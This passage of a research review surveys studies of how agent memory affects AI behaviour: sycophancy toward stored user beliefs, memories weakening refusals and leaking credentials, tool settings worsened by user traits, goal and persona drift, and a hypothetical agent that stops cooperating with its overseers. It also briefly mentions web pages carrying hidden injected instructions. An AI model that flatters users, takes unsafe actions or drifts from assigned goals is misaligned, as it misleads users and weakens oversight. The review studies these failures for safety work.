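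Warnings in the prompt helped only partly in all of these experiments. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. Average unsafe behaviour in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a similar warning cut GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales from 100% to 0% but left them at 100% in service. It made two other models worse in sales. In MemEvoBench, safety instructions reduced unsafe advice in the first round from 76.2% to 55.5% but had little effect in the tool tests.

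A tool that replaces misleading memories with corrected ones worked better, and it lets the agent keep a memory of the subject. In the third round, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of unsafe advice from 55% to 14% without feedback, and from 80% to 30% with biased feedback. The agent could also search the web in these cases, which may account for some of the improvement. But most models became less accurate at spotting misleading memories as the rounds went on.

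### Whether the amount of memory matters

Zhao and colleagues' control makes it unlikely that length alone weakens refusals, but irrelevant memories may still matter. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) first showed that violations can accumulate over time even without memory. They ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before it collapsed. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated both with and without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

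The researchers therefore gave office assistants the same test requests after different amounts of history, without storing the responses. They attributed a violation to memory only if the same model responded safely without memory and the unsafe content could have come from a retrieved record. On the harder requests in two simulated offices, the rate of these violations rose to between 30% and 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old records, but stayed at around 10% to 20% for a system that favoured recent ones. Shuffling the history changed some results but didn't remove the upward trend. The rate doesn't subtract cases in which memory made a response safer, so it doesn't measure memory's net effect on safety.

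A larger store gives these assistants more chances to retrieve the wrong thing, such as one patient's details when another patient with the same illness asks a question. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that had a note in memory describing a routine task that could expose passwords or other credentials. They left the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless conversations between developers and the agent. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and software. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (2 of 20 tests) on one platform and 30% (6 of 20) on another.

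The added conversations were unrelated to the task, but they often mentioned configuration files and services, which could have made handling credentials seem normal. They could also have crowded out signs of danger. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but a version that added the same number of tokens about cooking would help.

Agents can also become safer from what they read. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, where they could rewrite the files that hold their core instructions. The researchers then gave one rewritten file to four models and attacked each with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded less often against every model. The success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% for Qwen3-32B, but for two models only one fewer attack succeeded. The improvement is probably because much of the forum's popular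 content was about safety.

*The Memory Trap* (2026), which tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, suggests that safety depends partly on how software turns experience into memory. The model wrote notes after sessions in which it was told "you should prioritize speed here". In later tasks, these notes raised the rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons, from 18% to 30% in one and from 7% to 29% in another. When the model received transcripts of the same sessions instead, the rate stayed close to its level without memory.

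The transcripts contained the same instruction, so keeping it was not enough to cause the harm. Only 22% of GPT-5.6's notes and 6% of Claude models' notes tied the priority to the original task. Most of the notes left out the word "here" and any equivalent wording. In this case the agent would have been safer if it had remembered more of what the user said.

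## How memories of the user distort answers and actions

An assistant can store exactly what a user said and still misuse it. Xiang and colleagues, who built MemSyco-Bench to study such cases, give the example of a user who once mentioned that his school taught him the Great Wall of China is visible from space. Later he asks whether it is, without mentioning his school. The software adds the old remark to the prompt because it closely matches the question. If the model then answers yes, it is being sycophantic, because it has agreed with the user at the expense of accuracy, even though he expressed no opinion this time.

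The remark is very weak evidence. Suppose the model starts out 95% sure that the wall isn't visible from space, and that 70% of people would believe it was visible if that were true, while 60% would believe it if it were false. The user's belief should then lower the model's confidence only to about 94%. To change its answer, the model would have to treat the user as more than 19 times as likely to hold that belief if the wall were visible as if it weren't.

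An agent can also treat a memory as an instruction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent that throwing belongings away is never right, and asks for a method he calls Sentimental Archiving, which keeps everything. The agent accurately records this preference in his profile. In a new conversation, he asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent applies his preference to the client, telling them to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

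### How often models misuse memories

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 cases. Each case paired a new question with a list of 4 to 16 memories (statements about a user). In 200 cases, the list included memories from an unrelated part of the user's life. In another 200, it included the user's beliefs or traits, and the question called for an objective answer. The other 100 tested whether the model used memories that would help. The table shows the percentage of cases that some of the models failed.

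| Model | Used irrelevant memories | Sycophancy | Failed to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | 13.0 | 88.0 | 53.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5 | 100.0 | 4.0 |
| Median of all 18 | 53.0 | 97.8 | 16.5 |

Ordinary users would encounter these failures less often, because the researchers searched for difficult cases. Their software wrote variations of each case, tried them on three models, and developed the ones that caused the most failures. It then tested the best candidates on more models. Only 251 of the 875 candidates for the first group remained after this step and the removal of near-duplicates. In a comparison on five models, the extra testing raised the failure rate in that group by about 15 percentage points. It raised the rate in the sycophancy cases by only about 3 points, because the models were already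 failing most of those.

The scoring was also strict. Each model answered each question in the first two groups three times, and one bad answer was enough to fail the case. With a single answer per case, the median failure rates would be about 28% for irrelevant memories and 87% for sycophancy. The strict rule therefore explains nearly half of the original failure rate for irrelevant memories but little of the rate for sycophancy. A language model judged the answers and sometimes made mistakes. When a person checked a sample, about a third of the answers it had failed for irrelevant memories were acceptable, as were about a sixth of those it had failed for sycophancy.

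Some of the sycophancy would have occurred without memory. Five models failed about 30% of the sycophancy cases on average when they received no memories. The judge still saw the memories, so it may have penalized answers that only happened to agree with the user. In another test, Pulipaka and colleagues replaced the memories with ones from other cases, and sycophancy failures fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The replacements also added text about a user, so the content of the original memories must have caused most of the failures.

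Stricter retrieval reduced the misuse but removed most of the benefit. The researchers let through only memories whose similarity to the question exceeded a threshold. Raising it from 0% to 60% changed the average failure rates as follows:

| Kind of failure | Threshold 0% | Threshold 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Used irrelevant memories | 50 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 88 | 14 |
| Failed to use helpful memories | 20 | 97 |

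The higher threshold had nearly the same effect as turning memory off. The scoring probably exaggerates the loss, because an answer that used only some of the helpful memories counted as a failure, and most of these cases needed more than two memories. But similarity is also a poor guide to which memories will help, since a misleading remark like the one about the Great Wall can closely match the question.

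Filtering with a language model was less drastic. It reduced irrelevant use of memories from 50% to 31% and raised failures to use helpful ones from 19% to 27%, but sycophancy hardly changed. This may be because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is relevant to a question about that subject, so the filter would also need to detect that the belief is poor evidence.

### When extraction drops the correction

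PersistBench starts with short statements, so it can't show whether a model would do better with the whole conversation. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Recalling Too Well*, using a benchmark called MIST. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality, they generated a conversation in which a user expresses a misconception that leads to a wrong answer. The moral questions came from a collection that excludes controversial norms.

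Models then answered each question with no context, with the full conversation, or with the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. For questions that a model had answered correctly without context, the researchers measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows these percentages for GPT-5.2.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
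|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Full conversation | 1.1 | 5.7 |
| Mem0's memories | 3.5 | 41.2 |
| MemOS's memories | 2.6 | 34.3 |
| Zep's memories | 3.7 | 18.1 |

The effect on moral questions was large for other models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect on science and medical questions was much smaller, at least for GPT-5.2, perhaps because the model had firmer knowledge of those subjects.

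Mem0 supplied only one or two short memories for each moral question. It focused on what the user said, so it kept the user's error but usually dropped the assistant's correction. Bensal and colleagues tested this by varying how the users and assistants behaved in the conversations. The table shows how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on moral questions.

| What happened in the conversation | Full conversation | Mem0 | MemOS |
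|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant supported the user | 15.5 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| Assistant criticized the user's view | 5.3 | 42.1 | 31.0 |
| Assistant criticized it and the user backed down | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |

The assistant's criticism made a large difference when the model could read it, but almost none with Mem0. Zep kept more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant was critical. A retraction by the user helped with every system, because even a system that stored only the user's views could record it.

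Memory also helped correct the model's mistakes. When the user was right and the model had been wrong, the earlier conversation or the memories from it led the model to the right answer on 38% to 43% of science and medical questions and 72% to 87% of moral ones. The percentages for moral questions are based on few cases, because GPT-5.2 on its own got only about ten of the 200 wrong. A system that discarded users' opinions would lose these corrections.

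Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, but their follow-up tests suggest that presentation matters about as much. They gave the model either the full conversation or the extracted memories, and varied the prompt around them. The table shows how often the model switched its answers to moral questions. The 5.7% figure comes from the main test.

| Content | Presented as earlier chat | Minimal prompt | Presented as memories |
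|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 5.7 | 12.6 | 21.4 |
| Extracted memories | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.2 |

The top row kept the full conversation, yet the model switched nearly four times as often when the prompt presented it as memories, possibly because models treat anything under that label as settled information they are supposed to use. Extraction made the problem worse by removing the other side of the argument.

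Losing detail wasn't harmful in itself. When the researchers replaced the extracted memories with summaries of different lengths, sycophancy fell at every length, and shorter summaries weren't consistently worse than longer ones. They also tested three changes to Mem0, whose sycophancy rate on moral questions was 41.0% in these runs. Warning that memories might be misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%, and including the assistant's side of the conversation in extraction lowered it to 20.3%. Replacing extraction with a summary of both sides, about a fifth as long as the conversation, lowered it to 12.8%.

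The last two changes also slightly improved Mem0's score on a separate test of factual recall, but neither is ready for use. The software labelled the assistant's replies as the user's in order to include them, so the memories often recorded the error and the correction as one confused opinion. The summaries could not incorporate later changes, so they would probably become less reliable as a user's history grew.

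### When the full conversation misleads too

On MemSyco-Bench's factual questions, giving models the full dialogue lowered their accuracy about as much as giving them the incomplete records kept by memory systems. Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 49.1% of the questions correctly with no memory, but only 30.6% with the full dialogue. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, fell from 74.3% to 61.7%. With seven memory systems, Qwen scored between 26% and 36% and DeepSeek between 56% and 63%.

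The two benchmarks differ in what the full transcript contains. In MIST, users argue for a wrong view and the assistant often objects, so the full transcript includes the correction. Xiang and colleagues planted natural-sounding signs of familiarity, habit or past choice, and avoided obviously false claims. Such remarks give an assistant less reason to object, so the transcript may contain the misleading cue without a correction.

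GPT-5.2 may also be better than Qwen3-8B at ignoring a bad cue, and neither benchmark tested the same model on both sets of conversations. But GPT-5.2 also switched more often after reading a full conversation in which the assistant had supported the user's error. A complete record protects a model only if it contains good reasons to reject the error and the model gives them enough weight.

MemSyco-Bench has four other kinds of task. One tests whether the model can tell if a preference applies. For example, a user who likes concise writing may still need a detailed report for his team. In another, a preference conflicts with evidence, as when a user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than a rival. The other two test whether the model follows a preference that has changed and whether it uses valid preferences in personal advice. The table shows the percentage of answers DeepSeek got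 right. "Simple search" is an ordinary similarity search, and A-Mem is another memory system.

| What the model received | Facts | Limits of a preference | Conflicting evidence | Changed preference | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 61.7 | 79.0 | 59.7 | 77.7 | 60.3 |
| Simple search | 59.3 | 79.0 | 84.3 | 78.3 | 49.0 |
| A-Mem | 61.1 | 83.0 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Mem0 | 63.4 | 28.0 | 41.7 | 56.9 | 55.3 |

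When a preference conflicted with evidence, searching the history worked much better than reading all of it. Searching may have helped by putting the preference and the evidence close together, without the rest of the dialogue around them. Mem0 often failed during retrieval. In tests with Qwen, it retrieved the preference without the evidence in about half of these cases. For personal advice, however, reading the whole history gave the best results.

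With Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61% to 62% of Qwen's errors occurred after the software had retrieved the relevant memory, so better retrieval would not have been enough to prevent them.

Telling the model to be careful had mixed results. When Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek to use memory only where appropriate, its score with the full dialogue as memory rose by 31.6 percentage points on conflicting evidence, but its scores on personal advice fell by 13 to 21 points with every kind of memory tested. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average scores with all four kinds of memory, so rechecking did not usually lead the model to discard a misleading memory.

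### Agents that write their own notes

These benchmarks supply the memories or have separate software extract them. Mao and colleagues studied agents that choose what to write down. Their benchmark, PASB, has 1,600 tasks and covers 16 models, each running on two open-source agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In every task, a user makes a claim during a five-turn conversation. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep the agent's notes, and the user asks three neutral questions in a new session. Half of the claims come from PersistBench, and the rest come from a collection of personal dilemmas posted on an advice forum.

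The failure rate averages four measures, such as whether an answer sided with the claim or treated it as fact. It was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it hadn't. The 35.6% is a baseline that can't be due to memory, because nothing about the claim had reached the new session.

The gap between the figures might exaggerate the effect of saving, since an agent inclined to agree with a claim may also be more likely to save it. But when Mao and colleagues compared runs of the same task, those where the agent saved the claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often. Among runs with the same model and agent system, the difference was 25.3 points.

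The notes often made the user's claims sound more authoritative. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure, though the user had not presented it that way. In 25.0%, the note didn't mention that the claim came from the user. Later answers agreed with the claim most often when the note had overstated it. These notes left out the source of a statement and how firmly the user held it, much as some notes in *The Memory Trap* left out the word "here".

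A saved claim also raised the failure rate from 17.8% to 43.4% on questions about a different part of the user's life.

Newer models failed much less often overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol, partly because newer models challenged more claims and saved fewer. But when the newest models saved a claim, they failed 40.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% when they didn't.

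Mao and colleagues tested several remedies on one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows the model's failure rate with Hermes-Agent when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim.

| Remedy | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 36.3 |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6 |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3 |
| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8 |

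The most effective remedy didn't delete anything. Even when users asked for a correction or deletion, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained in the notes. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from changes in how the notes presented those claims. The study didn't measure whether treating every note as unverified made the agent less useful, but the weaker personal advice in Xiang and colleagues' tests suggests that it might.

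A strong instruction not to save the claim also helped, reducing how often the agent saved it from 22.8% to 14.2% and the failure rate across all subjects from 35.3% to 29.3%. A weaker warning had little effect.

### From answers to tool settings

A user can read a sycophantic answer and disagree with it, but may never see the settings an agent chooses when it runs software. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether memories of a user's personality affect these settings. In one example, the agent remembers that the user skims novels. It then has to merge a large product catalogue, and it chooses a "quick" check of the data when the job needs a "comprehensive" one.

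Their benchmark has 105 scenarios based on five traits: impatience, thrift, preference for simplicity, risk tolerance and self-reliance. The memories come from the user's private life, and the tasks come from work in fields such as healthcare and finance. The researchers recorded the settings each model chose without memories, then added memories and measured what share of the important settings got worse. Across eight models, memories that reflected a trait worsened 38% to 83% of these settings, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories of similar length.

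Dabas and colleagues deliberately tested a worst case, using software to revise each scenario over four attempts to change GPT-5.2's settings as much as possible. They state that the results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Some of the memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers used memories of the same trait with no shared words, the effect fell to 85% of its original size for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4. Shared wording therefore explains part of the result, and more of it for GPT-5.4 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

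Dabas and colleagues also examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to see whether a memory works like an instruction. They recorded how this activity changed when a prompt explicitly told the model to be, say, impatient, and found that memories of an impatient user changed it in the same direction. They then pushed the activity the opposite way in 66 cases where memories had led to a bad setting, and the model returned to the correct setting in 49 of them. This is fairly direct evidence that the model was treating a description of the user as an instruction, though it comes from a single model.

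Extraction can make this mistake easier. The problem persisted when three memory systems stored and retrieved the traits, and they often removed the personal context. For example, a note that the user skims novels at bedtime could become a general preference for speed, and the model would then have no reason to think the preference doesn't apply at work.

The researchers also scanned 6,062 publicly available tools and flagged 608 that had a vulnerable kind of setting. They tested copies of 50 flagged tools and found memories that worsened the settings of 42. The same process worked on only 3 of 50 unflagged tools. In one test, an agent made public a code project that was subject to US health-privacy rules. The copies weren't connected to any live service, so no real project was at risk.

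A prompt telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every misleading memory, but this was easy because the benchmark kept private life and work apart. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the useful memories. The useful memories in these cases included indirect clues, such as a note that the user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, which matters for meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet.

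### What OpenAI reported about ChatGPT

All of these experiments used invented users, and there is much less evidence about real ones. In the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and an attempt to make better use of memory. The company wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse "in some cases", but that it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". It gave no figures for either claim.

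OpenAI also acknowledged that its checks before release included no specific tests for sycophancy. The lack of evidence for a broad effect is therefore only weak reassurance, and it concerns an older model and an older version of ChatGPT's memory.

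## Whether stable values need forgetting

An assistant that flatters its user, or a coding agent whose stored strategies weaken its refusals, starts with acceptable standards and then departs from them. RobD makes a more basic claim, that an agent with perfect, equal-weight recall may never form firm values at all. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. An agent has firm values only if some considerations reliably outrank others.
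2. To rank considerations, the agent needs contrast between them.
3. Contrast comes from fading, as trivial memories lose weight and important ones keep it.
4. Nothing fades in an agent with perfect recall, so nothing stands out.
5. That agent therefore forms no firm values.

The third step assumes that an agent that remembers everything gives every memory equal weight. But an agent could keep a complete log and, from the day it stored them, give a promise ten times the weight of a passing remark, without either ever fading.

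Fading by age alone would also make the wrong memories stand out. If an agent halves the weight of every record each month, a promise from six months ago has 1/64 of the weight of a whim from today. RobD suggests that the agent should learn which memories to fade by seeing what leads to success. But to judge success, it must already have at least some of its values.

An agent can still have firm values if it weights all its memories equally. Suppose it has 1,000 memories that bear on whether to lie, and 900 of them count against lying. With equal weights, one new memory in favour of lying lowers the share against it from 90% to 89.9%. If the agent instead multiplies the weight of old memories by 0.95 each time it adds a new one, the same memory lowers the share from 90% to 85.5%. In this simple model, the agent that never forgets has the steadier values. RobD's worry fits better when the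 memories are split 500 to 500, because a single new one can then create a majority, but reducing the weight of old memories makes those swings larger.

### Forgetting and overfitting

The best scientific support for RobD's view comes from neuroscience. In *The Persistence and Transience of Memory*, Richards and Frankland (2017) argue that memory exists to improve decisions, and that forgetting is as important as remembering for that purpose. They doubt that brains forget mainly to make room, since by one estimate they use, a tenth of the brain's neurons could store about a billion separate memories.

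One benefit they propose is protection against overfitting, which happens when a model matches past data so closely that it predicts new data badly. Their example is a person who memorizes the pattern on every football she has seen. She would do better to remember that footballs are generally made of pentagons and hexagons, because that helps her recognize the next one.

Something similar could happen with moral rules. Suppose ten people complain that an agent lied to them, and all ten lies happened on the phone. If the agent fits its experience too closely, it might learn only not to lie on the phone. If it had forgotten that the conversations were by phone, it would be more likely to learn not to lie at all.

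Engineers reduce overfitting with methods called regularization. One of them, weight decay, resembles forgetting. At each training step, it changes a weight w as follows:

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × g

Here g is the direction in which the error rises, η is the size of the step and λ is the strength of the decay. If ηλ is 0.01, a weight that the data no longer support halves in about 69 steps, while weights that the data still support survive. Richards and Frankland also describe this in terms of probability. Training a network for perfect recall means finding the weights that make its stored data most probable, while regularized training finds the weights that are most probable given the data and a prior preference for simple explanations.

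The analogy supports simple rules more than deleting records. Weight decay shrinks the weights but doesn't remove training examples, and more examples usually reduce overfitting. The agent with ten complaints could keep every detail, adopt the simple rule, and check that rule when someone complains about a lie in an email. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* lists forgetting as one possible way to gain general knowledge. Another is to identify features that recur across many memories, which doesn't require losing any of them.

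Richards and Frankland describe flexibility as the second benefit of forgetting, which seems to count against RobD. In one experiment, researchers taught flies that one of two smells came with an electric shock, then switched the smells. Flies that forgot more slowly had more trouble learning the new pairing. In another, mice learned where a platform was in a water maze. Researchers then made them forget the location by increasing the growth of new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. These mice were quicker to find the platform after it moved. In a related task, the benefit appeared only when the new lesson conflicted with the old one. Forgetting made the animals' old lessons easier to replace, but RobD wants convictions that resist erosion.

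Animals may forget something without losing the record of it. *Registered Report: Transcriptional Analysis of Savings Memory Suggests Forgetting is Due to Retrieval Failure* presents molecular evidence that sea slugs retain a trace of a lesson they no longer act on. Scientists still disagree about how general this is. If it is common, biological forgetting is closer to RobD's cold archive than to deletion.

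### People who forget very little

The Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied Solomon Shereshevsky, who could forget something only by willing himself to. Richards and Frankland cite Luria's account that Shereshevsky remembered individual events in exquisite detail but couldn't generalize across them. This fits the overfitting analogy, but it is a single case. Shereshevsky also had strong synaesthesia, in which sounds and words set off images and tastes, and this could explain some of his difficulties. Luria described him as a dreamer who drifted between jobs, which is the closest the case comes to showing weak commitment, but it doesn't show that his memory was the cause.

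Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious* describes a more extreme case. After a riding accident, Funes remembers everything he perceives, and it bothers him that a dog seen from the side has the same name as that dog seen from the front a minute later. The story illustrates the hypothesis but, as fiction, isn't evidence for it.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory can recall what happened on most days of their lives. According to *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories*, some of them regard it as a disadvantage. In 2006, Parker, Cahill and McGaugh described the first case, a woman who found her constant recollection exhausting. In 2012, LePort and colleagues found that 11 such people remembered dated events far better than a control group, had more obsessive tendencies and showed some differences in brain structure, but were not generally better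 at laboratory memory tests. Patihis and colleagues reported in 2013 that 20 people with this ability were about as susceptible to false memories as 38 people without it.

These people therefore don't have perfect retention, and certainly not equal-weight recall. The three studies measured memory, brains and mental habits, but not how firmly people held their values or whether they kept their commitments, so the studies neither support nor refute RobD's claim.

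In post-traumatic stress disorder, memories of a terrible event return vividly and against the person's will. The disorder shows that memory can do great harm when it doesn't fade, but it is close to the opposite of equal-weight recall, because one memory overwhelms the others. Exposure therapy, a standard treatment, has patients revisit the memory until it distresses them less, rather than trying to erase it.

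### Character without new memories

People with severe amnesia can have values without a working record of recent events. In *Moral Judgment in Episodic Amnesia* (2016), Craver and colleagues found that people with very poor memory for events in their own lives judged moral dilemmas similarly to other people. McCormick and colleagues, also in 2016, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus were more likely than healthy volunteers to reject harming one person to save several. The results conflict on whether such damage changes moral judgement, but patients in both studies had clear moral views.

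Other people also seem to judge someone's identity more by character than by memory. Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 family members of patients with Alzheimer's or one of two other neurodegenerative diseases. Changes in moral traits best predicted whether relatives felt the patient had become a different person, while memory loss had little effect. The study measured relatives' impressions and did not test how patients behaved.

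These findings suggest that established values can survive even when a person can't recall the events that formed them. If so, the number of events a mind can recall may matter less to its values than RobD supposes. The findings don't show that someone could develop values without memory, since most adults with amnesia formed theirs before they became ill.

### Herd's worry about settling too firmly

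Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, worries about almost the opposite problem, that if an agent remembers its conclusions, some of them may change how it applies its values. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most of people's mental work, to have a memory because a worker who can't learn on the job is not very useful.

Suppose developers train an agent to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. While working on something else, it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and it stores this conclusion. Its basic values haven't changed, but it now applies them very differently. Herd compares this to a child who learns where meat comes from and becomes a vegetarian.

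The agent might keep revising its beliefs and goals until they are consistent and it no longer wants to change them. Herd calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could be good or bad for alignment, possibly depending on the order in which the agent reached its conclusions. Unlike RobD, who fears that the agent will never settle on its beliefs and goals, Herd fears that it will do so before anyone has checked its reasoning.

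Herd doubts that developers could simply prevent this kind of learning, because it is hard to separate from learning that makes the agent useful. Learning where to file reports doesn't affect the agent's values, but learning that it can avoid complaints by hiding an action might.

Commenters on LessWrong mostly extended Herd's argument. One, plex, described it as one of the main reasons most current alignment work would fail on future systems. Herd replied that this work still matters, because these agents will have a language model at their core, but that it probably leaves a gap. Another, StanislavKrym, suggested that an obedient agent might work out that its widespread use was bad for humanity and stop cooperating. Herd thought this was one of many possible outcomes, and that nobody could yet predict which was likely.

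The commenter Noosphere89 unintentionally raised the strongest challenge by arguing that a model with fixed weights can learn only from its context window, and that such learning is too weak to matter. If so, a store of written conclusions could hardly transform an agent's values. But the experiments on sycophancy and tool settings suggest that a few stored sentences can have a large effect. Another commenter, gwern, judged from ChatGPT's behaviour that its new memory in 2025 retrieved and summarized text and did not retrain the model for each user. People can inspect and delete conclusions stored as text much more easily than those that training has spread through a model's weights.

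### How debate and reading change a model's answers

Herd wanted researchers to test whether agents' beliefs and values change as they accumulate experience. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models a set of questions, gave them something to do, and then asked the same questions again in the same context.

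In some tests, two models debated moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political figures, or researched them online, and answered political questions. The researchers also measured actions, such as which tool the model chose when each choice implied a political position. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

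| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions | Research: answers | Research: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

The debates and the reading used different questions, so the table can't show which activity is more persuasive. The figures also include ordinary variation between answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports that, for four model settings, scores from the same model 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average. Scores from these models and others on the same day mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

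GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its political answers after online research and 13.5% after reading, so random variation probably explains little of the change after reading. Random variation may explain more of the changes in actions, which were about as common after research as after reading.

More context did not always produce more change. In tests where one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, stated beliefs mostly shifted early, while actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative texts, but with progressive texts a shift usually came early or not at all.

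Geng and colleagues also hid the sentences most relevant to each political question. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers in this smaller test, about as many as with the full text. They conclude that the broader framing of the text matters more than specific information on the topic. But reading only the ten most relevant sentences changed 77% of the answers. A book's argument is probably repeated throughout, so either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text may be enough to change the answers.

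A model that hears a good argument about a moral dilemma should sometimes change its answer. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested seven models with 2,400 records of conversations spread over several sessions. The models that adapted most to users were poor at resisting unwarranted drift, while those that kept closest to the facts missed legitimate changes of belief. An agent can therefore score well for stability because it fails to learn.

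### Whether an agent's persona and goals drift

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks at personas, the characters and manners of speaking that models adopt. The researchers collected 57 long coding sessions from real users. They copied the context at various points and asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, leaving the original session undisturbed. A model that would normally say it had no preferences might answer "Python" when asked about its favourite programming language. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length.

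In one session tested on 23 models, 17 moved at least 0.3 points away from the usual assistant manner on a scale from 0 to 3. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the drift probably came from the kind of text rather than the agent's own history.

The size of the drift depends heavily on which judge measures it. The main judge, a language model, found an average gap of 0.165 points across the sessions, but judges from five model families disagreed even about the drift's direction. The model's answers to questions about whether it was an AI assistant hardly changed. Naming a favourite language is clearer evidence of a change in the model's manner than of a change in its values.

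These sessions also included 169 context compactions. On average, compaction changed the drift by only 0.03 points, so this kind of forgetting did not restore the original persona. A reminder of about 78 tokens did restore it, but part of the reminder told the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, which is close to giving it the expected answer.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured persona drift from models' internal activity and found it most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy. Coding conversations generally stayed stable. This seems to conflict with *ContextEcho*, but that paper used a different measure and studied agents' work sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps.

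Drift in a model's goals matters more than drift in its tone. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway et al. (2025) had agents manage investments with the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. News articles and messages from colleagues then pushed the agents towards the other goal. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

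*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with newer models. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In these tests, drift depended more on the mistakes in the record than on its length.

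In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the developer's instructions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept following the old goal. The version of Claude that reasoned before answering usually switched to the new one, as did the GPT and Gemini models. An agent's history can therefore lead it to hold its goals too rigidly as well as too loosely.

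Drift can also be rare. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated societies of agents with assigned values and found low rates of drift for every model. GPT-4o was the most stable, with 1.9% of its agents drifting on the stricter of two measures. The study measured drift from each agent's first two conversations, so it would miss an agent that failed to express its assigned values from the start.

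### Values in the weights and statements in memory

In all these experiments, a model's weights stayed the same while the text it worked from changed. This makes it possible to separate two things that people call an agent's values, both of which affect its behaviour. One is the set of tendencies that training leaves in the weights, such as a reluctance to deceive. The other is any statement about values in the prompt or memory store, such as "always put the customer first".

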